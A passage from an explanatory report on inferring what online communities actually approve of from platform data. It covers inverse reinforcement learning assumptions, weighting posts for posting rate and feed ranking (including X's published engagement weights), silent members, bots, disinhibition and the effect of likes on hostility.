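| The person always acts optimally | None | None, since even error-free data cannot fix the ranking |
| Noisy rationality | Any, as long as the best action is still the likeliest and no action is impossible | A wrong b |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

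The middle row is useful for platform data. In the earlier example, the writer valued civility 1 point above mockery, but likes worth 2 points led the learner to infer the opposite preference. If the likes were worth only half a point, the writer would still choose the civil reply 62% of the time. The learner would then underestimate how much the writer cares about civility but still correctly infer that the writer prefers it to mockery. A distortion reverses the inferred preference only when it changes which action is most common.

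A wrong b is the mildest error in the table because it only rescales the inferred values. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats it as a rescaling, and covers people who are slightly mistaken about their own goal. It finds that the learned reward function carries over to new situations about as well as the person's own behavior does. But it assumes that a reward function close to the true one explains everything the person does, which rules out users who reply in order to object.

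None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate, the number that sets how much less a person cares about later rewards than immediate ones. Skalse and Abate find this surprising because researchers often pick the rate rather arbitrarily. Someone who posts an insult for the thrill and loses a friend over it a week later may have cared about the friend but given little weight to consequences a week away. An algorithm that used the wrong rate could infer that the friend never mattered to them. The models are just as sensitive to errors about the consequences of actions.

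However, these results are all-or-nothing, and Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct rate would give nearly correct values. Hong and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from a wrong discount rate, but it can be very loose. For their grid, which has five possible moves and a 3-point goal, the formula gives a limit of 500 on the model error when the person's rate is 0.98 and the learner's is 0.97, which excludes almost nothing. The evidence that a slightly wrong rate does little damage therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

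Developers can also make weaker assumptions about people and accept less complete conclusions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as new forum members. If a developer assumes only that a person's choices become as good, on average, as always taking the best option, the developer can identify the favorite option but can't count on recovering how much the person values the others. If the developer assumes that the person gradually settles into noisy rationality, the other values can be recovered too, with an average error that shrinks over time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) models people for whom attention takes effort, which probably describes most people scrolling through a feed. Its method returns a set of reward functions and estimates of that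 effort that fit the behavior. A set is less convenient than a single answer, but developers can use it to see which conclusions the data support.

### Modeling a bias, or learning it from data

A bias can help a learner that understands it. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed, so the learner could infer almost nothing from watching them. Its log loss, a measure of how little probability it gave to the truth, was 1.383, and guessing at random among four options gives 1.386. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on their values, and those who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake. The log loss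 fell to 0.690, about what the learner would get from narrowing four options down to two.

Something similar could work for likes. If a writer stays civil when mockery would earn 5 likes but turns to mockery when it would earn 20, the learner can estimate roughly how much civility is worth to them. If a writer always stays civil, the learner can tell only that they value civility more than the likes mockery would have earned. The learner would need to know how many likes each writer expected and how much they valued a like. It would also end up with a record of what it takes to corrupt each writer, which is dangerous information for a platform to have.

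Chan and colleagues found that a learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy could end up further from the truth than its initial guess. The learner often did much better when its model included the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, so a rough model of how likes affect people may be well worth having. All of this evidence comes from simulations, because researchers can check an inferred reward function only when they know the true one.

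The remaining option is to let the learner work out people's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with 8,000 demonstrations by simulated people in small mazes. Some of these people were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident. A neural network learned how they turned values into actions. The researchers then checked how much of the available reward a planner could collect using the inferred values:

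| What the learner assumed | Share of the maximum reward, on average |
|---|---|
| People act optimally | 67.0% |
| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Biases learned, with true values known for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Biases learned, starting from the assumption that people are nearly optimal | 86.4% |
| Biases learned with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but both successful versions relied on more than observed behavior. One required knowing what people wanted in 7,000 cases, and no platform has that kind of information about its users. The other started from the normative assumption that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Using a neural network also reduced performance. With optimal demonstrators, the learned versions recovered about 87% of the reward, compared with 98.1% for an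 exact planning method.

The version without a starting assumption failed to infer people's values, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests it might. The failure would have been easy to miss because this version predicted behavior better than the versions that inferred values well. With optimal demonstrators in new mazes, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started by assuming near-optimal behavior. A platform that judges its models of users by how well they predict the next click could therefore pick the one that is worst at inferring what users want.

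## Correcting for who posts and what the feed shows

Even a learner with a perfect model of human behavior will misjudge a group if its data comes mostly from a few members. Simple arithmetic can correct for uneven posting and for ranking, as long as the learner knows how often each account posts and how likely each post was to appear in the feeds it collected. It can't correct for the missing views of people who never post.

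### How concentrated posting is

*Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel, 2024) argues that norms on social media often look more extreme than offline norms, which gives people false ideas of what others accept. It cites the figure that 3% of accounts produce 33% of content, from *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022), a study of 929,000 accounts that posted toxic comments over 18 months.

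The 33% is the toxic accounts' share of all comments, toxic or not, as Lee and colleagues explain. An account counted as toxic if software rated at least one of its comments as severely toxic, so by definition these accounts wrote all of the severely toxic comments. They wrote about 559 million comments, of which about 14 million, or one in 40, were toxic. Toxic comments therefore made up less than 1% of all Reddit comments in that period.

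The definition also exaggerates the concentration somewhat, because people who write more comments are more likely to have at least one flagged as toxic. The toxic accounts wrote about 600 comments each, and the other active accounts about 40. If the software wrongly flagged one in 5,000 harmless comments, a harmless account with 600 comments would have an 11% chance of counting as toxic, while one with 40 comments would have a 0.8% chance.

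Other figures of this kind count different things. Lee and colleagues cite research in which 1% of conflict-seeking Reddit communities produced 74% of all conflict on the site, but that figure counts communities and doesn't directly measure how many people took part. In another study, 8.5% of the Facebook users had shared any false news, and fewer than 0.5% had shared ten or more false articles. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) describes the same pattern for political content. The pattern is well supported, but its strength varies so much that a developer has to measure it on the platform in question.

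Readers are bad at allowing for differences in how often accounts post. In the first of three surveys by Lee and colleagues (1,090 Americans across all three), participants guessed that 38% of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment and that these accounts wrote 38% of all comments. The guess about comments was close to the true 33%, but the guess about accounts was more than ten times too high. Participants apparently assumed that toxic accounts post about as often as everyone else. A learner that treats the share of posts as the share of people makes the same mistake.

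Participants made the same error about Facebook, guessing that 47% of its users had shared false news and that 37% had shared ten or more false articles. In the second survey, 185 people sorted 20 real comments well into toxic and non-toxic, yet all but eight still overestimated how many accounts had posted toxic comments, so misunderstanding the word "toxic" doesn't explain the error. People who spent more time on Reddit guessed no better. However, the error shrinks to about 8 percentage points on the loosest definition of toxicity.

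In the third survey, some participants learned the true figures. They felt more positive afterwards and saw less moral decline in the United States, but they didn't become less cynical about or more trusting of people in general.

### How a ranker scores a post

Ranking adds a second distortion. The score that decides a post's place in a feed is a weighted sum of the user's predicted reactions, such as likes, replies and reports:

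$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{actions}} \text{weight of the action} \times P(\text{this user takes the action})$$

Twitter published its recommendation algorithm's engagement weights in March 2023. Arvind Narayanan writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had done so before. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a like at 0.5, a retweet at 1, a profile click at 12 and a reply at 13.5. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists a reply that the post's author then engaged with at 75. These weights replaced a first version in which a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*.

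X, formerly Twitter, released new code on January 20, 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A version of Musk's language model Grok now makes the predictions, but X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of them. By August a like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1, a reply for 5 and copying the post's link for 20, according to Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026). Unwelcome reactions have negative weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code, gives −43.2 in August for pressing "not interested".

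Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a civil post and a 1% chance of replying to it. With the August weights, the civil post scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. If the same user has a 4% chance of liking a hostile post and a 4% chance of replying to it, that post scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 and ranks higher in the feed. If the user also had a 0.3% chance of pressing "not interested" on the hostile post, its score would drop to 0.09, just below the civil post's. Whether ranking by engagement favors hostility therefore depends on the weights and on how often people say that they don't want something.

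JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the August code, explains that the weights apply to the predicted chance that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not to counts of likes and reports. Some people had misread the −234 weight on a report to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted chance would barely affect the score without a very large weight.

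X then adjusts the sum. JOPR found that when one author has several posts eligible for a feed, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and later ones no less than 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The system may also lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place. The discount for repeated authors counteracts the concentration of posting, but it applies only within a feed, so it has little effect on someone who posts steadily all week.

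### Weighting each post

A learner can undo both distortions by giving more weight to posts that were unlikely to reach it. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting:

$$\text{weight of a post} = \frac{1}{\text{author's posting rate} \times \text{chance of being shown}}$$

A hypothetical forum has 1,000 members. Fifty approve of hostility and each write 20 hostile posts a week. Another 250 disapprove and each write one civil post a week. The other 700 never post. That makes 1,000 hostile posts and 250 civil ones a week, so 80% of posts are hostile. If ranking doubles the exposure of hostile posts, they get 89% of views.

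Now suppose a learner collects posts from a sample of feeds, where each civil post has a 10% chance of appearing and each hostile post a 20% chance. On average it collects 200 hostile posts and 25 civil ones. A member who writes 20 hostile posts contributes an average of four, each with a weight of 1 / (20 × 0.2) = 0.25, so together they count as one person. A civil post has a weight of 1 / (1 × 0.1) = 10, because only about one in ten civil members appears in the collection and each of them has to count as ten people.

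| Correction | Hostile total | Civil total | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 25 | 89% |
| For ranking only | 1,000 | 250 | 80% |
| For posting rate only | 10 | 25 | 29% |
| For both | 50 | 250 | 17% |

The last row recovers the true numbers of members who post. In this example, the posting rate matters far more than the ranking because it differs 20-fold between the groups, while exposure differs only twofold.

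Counting each account once is simpler and also gives 17%, but only if the learner has the forum's complete log. If it has only the posts it saw in feeds, it will see about 49 of the 50 hostile members, who each had 20 chances to appear, and only 25 of the 250 civil ones. Counting those accounts gives 66%. The learner also needs each account's own posting rate, because dividing every post by the average for everyone who posts, about four a week, would not change the shares.

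In practice, developers will face at least two difficulties. One is that the example assumes people who approve of hostility write only hostile posts. The real accounts in Kumar and colleagues wrote about 39 other comments for every toxic one. If the 50 hostile members did the same, the weighted share of hostile posts would be only 0.4%, even though all 50 still approved of hostility. The weights turn a share of posts into an average over people, but the developer still needs a rule for inferring a person's views from their posts.

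The other difficulty is that rare posters get very large weights. Suppose one of the supposedly silent members actually posts about once a year, and this week's post is a sarcastic joke that the learner mistakes for hostility. Its weight is 1 / (1/52 × 0.2) = 260, which raises the estimate from 17% to 55%. Capping all weights at 20 would reduce the estimate to 22%, but it would also shrink the influence of everyone else who posts rarely, the people the correction was meant to bring back. Collecting posts for a year instead of a week is better where possible.

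### The members who never post

The 17% describes only the 300 members who post. The 700 silent members have a posting rate of zero, so the formula would divide by zero, and a large substitute weight wouldn't help because they have no posts to apply it to. Changing the weights only changes how much each of the 300 counts.

The share of the whole forum that approves of hostility could be anywhere from 5% (50 in 1,000), if none of the silent members approve, to 75% (750 in 1,000), if they all do. The log is equally consistent with both extremes. The gap of 70 percentage points equals the silent members' share of the forum, and another ten years of posts from the same 300 people wouldn't narrow it.

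A developer could assume that silent members resemble the ones who post, which would give 17%, or the ones who post least, which would give 5%. Neither assumption is safe, because people's reasons for staying silent may be related to their views. Lee and colleagues note that people who think a community behaves harmfully can become less likely to take part, or more harmful themselves. On a hostile forum, many members may stay silent because they disapprove, and others because they enjoy watching the fights.

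The solution is to survey a random sample of the silent members. If 2% of the sample approve of hostility, that suggests 14 of the 700 silent members do, and the estimate for the whole forum is (50 + 14) / 1,000 = 6.4%. The sample doesn't need to be large. If 4 out of 200 approve, the 95% margin of error for the whole forum's share runs from about 5% to 9%.

But this works only if the people in the sample answer. Suppose only 100 of the 200 reply, and two of those approve. If the other 100 all disapprove, the forum's share is about 6%, and if they all approve, it is about 41%. A poll open to anyone is even worse because it mainly attracts people who like giving their opinion. Platforms could do better because they can reach people who only read. JOPR notes that X's feed already has a place for surveys at the twelfth position, although a survey there would miss anyone who stops scrolling sooner.

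### Bots and people with several accounts

The weights count each account as one person. If ten people ran the 50 hostile accounts, five each, then only 10 of the 260 people who post would approve of hostility, or about 4%. If the learner knows which accounts belong to the same person, it can correct for this by pooling that person's posts and using their combined rate of 100 a week.

Without that knowledge, the correction makes manipulation easier. Suppose someone who wants the forum to look hostile creates 250 accounts and writes one hostile post from each. The hostile share of posts rises only from 80% to 83%, but the corrected estimate rises from 17% to 55% because each new account counts as much as a real member. Developers who weight by account therefore need some evidence that accounts belong to different people, such as a verified phone number or payment. Better still, they could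 sample people first and then look at what those people posted.

Bots should have a weight of zero when the aim is to learn what people think, but it is hard to filter them out without also removing people. In the example, a filter that wrongly discarded half of the hostile members for posting so often would cut the estimate from 17% to 9%. Relying on platforms' existing spam labels is also risky. JOPR explains that X tunes some of its spam detection to catch as much as possible, which produces more false alarms. According to Mick, one label, "fast reply spam", applies to replies sent within seconds of a stranger's post, and an angry person could easily reply that fast. Developers should test any filter on accounts whose owners they know, and compare the estimates with and without it.

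Fake accounts don't always distort an estimate much. Facebook said in 2017 that posts by Russian trolls had reached up to 126 million Americans, but Knowledge at Wharton's *What public discourse gets wrong about social media misinformation* notes that those posts made up only about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Removing them would hardly change an estimate based on the whole feed. They could still dominate a narrow topic, and fake accounts could distort an estimate far more if it counts accounts rather than views.

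### When the learner does not know who saw what

Outsiders usually can't calculate a post's chance of being shown, even from published code. Narayanan explains that the ranking depends on models trained on users' private data, which Twitter couldn't release without violating their privacy. Experts cited by Leibniz-HBI similarly complained that X's newer code leaves it unclear what data the system relies on. A post's score can't substitute for its chance of being shown, because reach may not rise in proportion to the score. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warns that their reach could have grown by less than two times or more than four, depending on the user and the post.

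The simplest remedy is to sample posts at random from the complete log instead of from feeds. The learner then only has to correct for posting rates, not for ranking. If it must use feeds, the platform could fill a few places in each one with randomly chosen posts and record each post's chance of being chosen. X may be close to being able to do this. JOPR found an unused mechanism in X's code that can withhold a random percentage of posts from particular viewers for experiments.

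Randomness also helps with posts the ranking never shows. The formula works only if every post has some chance of appearing, and many posts on X have none. The system shows only 35 of the candidates it gathers for a feed. Mick reports that once X labels a post as an insult aimed at someone, it never appears in the "For You" feeds of people who don't follow the author. A learner that collected posts only from those feeds would find no such insults and might infer that nobody on X writes them.

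Developers need to record dates when they estimate exposure, whatever method they use, because the feed's rules keep changing. By Mick's reading, X changed the weight for "not interested" four times between August and early December 2026, ending at −55.72, and the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. A learner that applied August's exposure estimates to posts from December would be correcting for outdated weights.

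If exposure remains unknown, developers can try several plausible values. With the same 200 hostile posts and 25 civil ones, 29% of the members who post approve of hostility if ranking gave both kinds equal exposure, 17% if it doubled the exposure of hostile posts, and 9% if it quadrupled it. The uncertainty about silent members is much larger. Even if developers knew that exposure was exactly doubled, the share for the whole forum could be anywhere from 5% to 75% without a survey of the 700 silent members. If a survey found 2% approval among those 700, the share would be between about 4% and 10%, even if exposure could be anywhere from equal to fourfold. A developer with a limited budget would learn more on this forum from asking a few hundred quiet members than from reconstructing the ranking.

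## Correcting for disinhibition and the pursuit of likes

Weighting posts correctly gives each member who posts the right influence on the estimate, but likes and online disinhibition may still make those posts misrepresent what the member thinks. A learner that wants to allow for this needs a human model that includes both influences:

$$\text{log-odds of a hostile post} = b \times (v + rL - kc)$$

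Here v is how much more the writer values hostility than civility when nobody else's reaction matters, so a positive v means the writer approves of hostility. L is the number of extra likes a hostile post earns, and r is what each like is worth to the writer. c is how strongly social consequences, such as seeing someone hurt or being thought rude, deter the writer from being hostile face to face. k is the share of that deterrent the writer still feels online, so k = 1 means there is no disinhibition.

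The writer in the earlier example valued civility 1 point above mockery, and the likes for mockery were worth 2 points, so v = −1 and rL = 2. Suppose the writer feels a social penalty online of kc = 0.5. With b = 1, the log-odds are −1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the writer is hostile 62% of the time. A learner that assumed plain noisy rationality would infer that v = 0.5 and that the writer approves of hostility. Given rL and kc, a learner could subtract 2 from the log-odds and add 0.5 to recover the true value of −1. This correction requires r, k and c, which nobody knows for real people.

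### How much restraint people lose online

Suler's 2004 paper lists six causes of disinhibition. Online, people can hide who they are (dissociative anonymity), nobody can see them (invisibility), and they don't have to face a reaction straight away (asynchronicity). They may experience the other person's messages as a voice in their own head (solipsistic introjection) or treat online life as make-believe (dissociative imagination). They also see fewer signs of other people's rank (minimization of authority). Suler expected these causes to interact with each other and with personality, so that some people would change slightly online and others dramatically. In the model, k therefore varies between people and between websites.

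Lack of eye contact may contribute more to online hostility than anonymity, which usually gets the blame. *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition* (Lapidot-Lefler and Barak, 2012) reports an experiment in which 142 students chatted online in pairs from separate rooms, under eight combinations of these three factors. Some shared identifying details, some could see each other from the side by webcam, and some kept up near-constant eye contact through close-up cameras. The researchers expected anonymity to have the strongest effect on hostile language. Only eye contact had a significant effect on its own, and anonymity mattered only in combination with it. According to Scientific American, participants were twice as likely to be hostile when they couldn't see their partner's eyes. Anonymous pairs who saw nothing but each other's eyes rarely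 made threats.

The experiment had only about 18 people per condition. Few real conversations involve near-constant eye contact, so some of the effect may have come from the strangeness of being stared at. Earlier research on anonymity was also inconsistent. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak cite one experiment in which people became more hostile when their names or addresses were disclosed. A developer who set k by checking whether a site requires real names could therefore be badly wrong, since two named people arguing by text still can't see each other's eyes.

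The evidence on confiding in others is broader but no easier to turn into a correction. Across 14 studies, the average correlation between anonymity and self-disclosure was 0.184, so anonymity accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how much people disclosed. The results differed considerably between studies, and neither the type of anonymity, nor the task, nor the method of measuring disclosure explained why. No single value of k would fit all these studies, and a value estimated from confessions might not apply to insults.

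### People who are hostile everywhere

Disinhibition may explain less online hostility than most people assume. In *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, Bor and Petersen (2021) ran eight studies with 8,434 participants to test whether online discussion changes people for the worse. In four surveys in the United States and Denmark, people reported how often they had been hostile in political discussions over the past 30 days, both online and face to face. The two scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.89. These correlations alone don't rule out disinhibition, since they could be just as high if everyone were twice as hostile online, but the average scores were also nearly equal. Where the averages differed, people reported slightly less hostility online. People who reported never being hostile face to face reported almost no hostility online.

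People may have given similar answers about online and offline hostility just to seem consistent. To check this, Bor and Petersen randomized which setting came first in two of the surveys and compared only the first set of answers. In one survey, people reported less hostility online than offline, and in the other there was no clear difference. People who said they would take large risks for money or status were more hostile in both settings.

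Online discussion can still feel much worse, because more people see each insult. On a scale from 0 to 1, Danish respondents' scores for witnessing insults to strangers were 0.21 higher online than offline. For insults to themselves, the difference was only 0.04.

*Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) extends the finding well beyond two countries, with a survey of 15,202 people in 30 countries. In every country, people who were more hostile online were also more hostile offline, with an overall standardized coefficient of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match). The paper also cites a Danish study that doesn't rely on self-reports, in which people with more hostile tweets had more criminal verdicts. Bor and colleagues caution that the influence could run from online to offline, with some people becoming radicalized online and then turning hostile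 offline. If so, offline behavior would also partly reflect the platform.

There are two reasons not to conclude that k is exactly 1. First, the surveys measured how often people were hostile, whereas k concerns how likely they are to be hostile in a given conversation. In the first American survey by Bor and Petersen, the hostility score was 0.07 in both settings, but people talked about politics less online (0.18) than face to face (0.25). That suggests somewhat more hostility per conversation online, although the steps on the scale are too uneven for an exact comparison. In a later American survey, people talked about politics almost equally often in both settings, and the difference in hostility per conversation largely disappeared. Second, people can't report insults they didn't notice giving, and they are more likely to give such insults in text. Some of the surveys asked about posts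 that a site had flagged or deleted, but this only partly solves the problem.

Even so, the surveys are a strong argument against giving everyone the same discount for disinhibition. Suppose a second writer is hostile 62% of the time both online and face to face, where there are no likes. Face to face, v − c must equal 0.5, and since c can't be negative, v is at least 0.5. This writer approves of hostility, unless friends reward insults with laughter much as a platform rewards them with likes. A learner that applied the first writer's correction would estimate v at −1 and wrongly conclude that the second writer disapproves.

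If most hostile posts come from people like the second writer, the weights for posting rate and exposure matter more than any correction for disinhibition. Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, linked surveys to 9.25 million posts and found that hostile users posted more often and had more followers. Those weights would reduce such users' influence without requiring assumptions about their psychology. For political hostility, a developer should probably start with no discount for disinhibition and add one only for users who are shown to be milder offline.

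### What likes teach people

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained software to recognize moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. If the likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled on one day, their model predicted 2–3% more outrage on the user's next day of tweeting. They controlled for feedback on the user's other tweets.

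This small effect is the response to one day's change among people who had been tweeting for at least a month, and often for years. It isn't an estimate of rL. The effect was weaker in users with longer histories, perhaps because they had already learned what earns likes. The total influence of likes on how someone writes could therefore be much larger than 2–3% without showing up in daily fluctuations.

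Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 participants each to test whether likes cause the change. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. When outraged tweets earned more likes, participants chose them increasingly often. Other people's posts also influenced them, since participants who had seen a feed that was 75% outrage mostly chose outrage in the first round, before they had received any likes. The researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn what earns likes, but not how much they care about likes in everyday life, which r measures.

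Likes also affect how often people post. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) studied over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. It modeled posting on the way animals press a lever faster when it delivers more food. Instagram users waited about 18% (roughly eight hours) less before posting again when their recent rate of likes was high. In an experiment, 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and took 10.9% longer between posts when each post earned 0–9 likes than when it earned 10–19.

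If hostile posts earn more likes, hostile people will post more often, and the forum will look more hostile even if nobody changes their tone. Weighting by posting rate already removes this part of the increase. A developer who then corrected as if the whole increase came from people changing their tone would correct for this part twice.

Newer studies support the general idea but suggest that r is not a single number. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) fitted the same kind of model to 16,613 Instagram users. Adolescents' average sensitivity to likes was 44% higher than adults', though the two groups overlapped almost completely. In a separate experiment with 194 people, a drop in likes hurt adolescents' mood more than adults', but posting speed did not differ between the high-like and low-like conditions. This experiment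 did not reproduce the earlier meme experiment's result, so the evidence that likes cause faster posting is weaker than it appears from the Instagram records alone.

*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of when 2,696 Twitter users posted. The best models combined learning from likes with habit, the tendency to keep posting at one's usual pace regardless of likes. Combined models also performed best in a second, preregistered sample. Frequent posters were more habitual, so the people who write most of the posts may respond least to recent likes. Turner and colleagues measured the pace of posting, not its tone. If tone works the same way, a user who learned to be hostile because it earned likes could stay hostile long after the likes stop, and a model that accounted only for current likes would wrongly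 infer that the user approves of hostility.

### Users who steer their own feed

Users may also act strategically to influence what the platform shows them, a possibility that Cen, Ilyas and Madry have studied. Someone tired of fights may leave hostile posts unanswered, even when they badly want to reply, because they know replies count heavily in the ranking. Another user may reply to a friend's dull posts just to keep seeing them.

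The model needs an extra term for a post's effect on the writer's future feed. If that effect is worth −1 to the first writer, the log-odds fall from 0.5 to −0.5 and the share of hostile posts falls from 62% to 38%. A learner given rL and kc but no feed term would then estimate v at −2 instead of −1.

The size of this term depends on what users believe about the ranking, whether or not they are right. It can change suddenly when a platform publishes its weights or a rumor about them spreads, so data from before and after may not be comparable. A platform could estimate the term by offering some users a mode in which their activity doesn't affect their feed and checking whether they behave differently, but only if those users believe the mode works as described.

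### What hiding the likes would reveal

Suppose the platform hides all likes from the first writer, so that rL = 0. The log-odds fall from 0.5 to −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, and the writer is hostile only 18% of the time. This drop of 2 equals the original value of rL. If b is unknown, the drop gives only the product b × rL, but that is enough to remove the effect of likes from the writer's other posts in the same setting.

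The remaining −1.5 is the difference between v and kc, and the experiment can't separate them. The writer may dislike hostility, or may enjoy it (v = 0.5) but hold back because of the social penalty (kc = 2).

Observing the writer face to face helps less than one might expect. Suppose the writer is hostile 5% of the time there, which corresponds to log-odds of −3. Face to face the full cost applies, so v − c = −3. The learner now has two equations but three unknowns, and all of these people would behave identically in both settings:

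| Writer's own view of hostility (v) | Social cost face to face (c) | Share felt online (k) | Hostile online, likes hidden | Hostile face to face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it (−1.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 18% | 5% |
| Dislikes it (−1) | 2 | 0.25 | 18% | 5% |
| Indifferent (0) | 3 | 0.5 | 18% | 5% |
| Enjoys it (1) | 4 | 0.625 | 18% | 5% |

The person in the last row would love to insult people but fears the consequences in both places. Because a social cost can't be negative, the data imply that v is at least −1.5, but they don't give it an upper limit. This is a small, practical example of the theorem that behavior alone isn't enough to separate values from the human model.

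A setting where k was known to be zero would reveal v directly, but anonymity doesn't guarantee that k is zero. Anonymous people can still feel guilty, and in the experiment by Lapidot-Lefler and Barak, eye contact with a stranger restrained them. The developer therefore needs some evidence of v or c from outside the log, such as the writer's own account of why they held back.

### Whether the social cost is noise

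The moderation tool's developers want to infer a prescriptive norm, and c is evidence of that norm because people expect social penalties for insults largely when others disapprove of insulting people. A learner that subtracted c as noise and kept only v would discard some of its best evidence.

But c combines several motives. Suppose the first writer's c is 2, with 1.5 from not wanting to hurt anyone and 0.5 from fear of retaliation. If we count concern for others as a value, the total is −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, so v alone greatly understates how much the writer objects to hostility. Fear of retaliation is much weaker evidence of a norm, since people also avoid provoking bullies. Expected disapproval is somewhere in between, because people can misjudge what others think, as the students who disliked heavy drinking did.

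If most people thought insults were acceptable online, their willingness to insult others there would reflect a different norm rather than disinhibition. Bor and Petersen tested this by asking 1,317 Americans to imagine the same political comments at a dinner party, at a town hall meeting, in a private chat group or on a public forum. One comment called people "stupid and irresponsible" for thinking current immigration levels were sustainable. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated comments only 0.03 less inappropriate online, and the difference in offensiveness was negligible. Ratings typically differed by about 0.1 from one comment to another.

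Participants who saw a bigger gap between online and offline standards were also no more hostile online. Each participant rated only four comments, so this measure of the gap is crude, but the result counts against the idea that people insult others online because they think the rules are looser there. It also supports using face-to-face restraint as evidence of what people find acceptable online, at least for political comments in the United States.

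Hostility is sometimes evidence of a norm. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, a study of waves of online outrage, treats online aggression as a way people punish those who break social norms, often to their own detriment and with no material gain. If hundreds of people insult a man who mocked a disabled child, a learner should infer that the group strongly disapproves of mocking disabled children and tolerates harsh punishment for it. A learner that only counted insults would conclude that the group approves of cruelty. To avoid this mistake, the learner has to record what each hostile poster is objecting to and estimate a separate v for unprovoked insults. Likes still distort the picture, because people who earn likes for outrage may express more of it than they feel. Brady and colleagues note that they measured only expressed outrage, and that platforms may make it diverge from felt outrage.

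### Natural experiments with likes and anonymity

Developers outside a platform can't usually hide likes at random, but they can study what happens when a platform changes its rules. Since 2021, for example, Instagram has let users hide the likes on their accounts. Comparing users who hide likes with those who don't would be misleading, because those who hide them may care about likes unusually much or little. Comparing the same users before and after they hide likes is better, but someone may hide them as part of a wider decision to spend less time arguing.

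Hiding likes also leaves other rewards in place. If 1 of the first writer's 2 points comes from replies and shares, hiding likes reduces hostility to 38% instead of 18%. A learner designed on the assumption that hiding likes removes every reward would estimate v − kc at −0.5 instead of −1.5, which understates the writer's objection to hostility. Habit could cause the same error in a short study.

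Changes in anonymity raise a different problem, because some people leave. Suppose a news site has 100 commenters who each write one comment a day, and 20 of them are hostile. The site starts requiring real names, and 10 of the hostile commenters quit. Hostile comments fall from 20% to 11%, and it looks as if real names made people more restrained, even though everyone who stayed behaves as before. Following only the people who stayed would avoid this mistake, but they may be the ones who cared least about anonymity. Sites may also tighten moderation when they introduce real names, which would make any remaining effect hard to interpret.

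A platform could do better by hiding likes for randomly chosen users for several months and analyzing everyone it selected, including those who stop posting. It would have to keep the ranking the same for both groups, so that the change affected only what writers see. Even then, users who couldn't see likes would read posts by people competing for them, and the experiments by Brady and colleagues suggest they would copy what they read. The platform could reduce this problem by randomizing whole forums instead of individual users, though it would need many forums to get a precise estimate.

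## Judging approval from clicks, replies and return visits

Members who never post may still click, like, read for an hour and come back the next day. A learner may be able to use these reactions to learn about the silent majority without a survey, but it has to decide what each kind of reaction is evidence of. It could get this badly wrong in the earlier reply example, where the same log fitted both a user who liked hostile posts and one who hated them.

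### Feeds that promote what users do not value

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared what X's feed promotes with what its users say they care about. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users and recorded how much each cared about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme. A browser extension collected each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds, and a language model labeled the values each post expressed. The researchers then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed. They measured alignment with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated.

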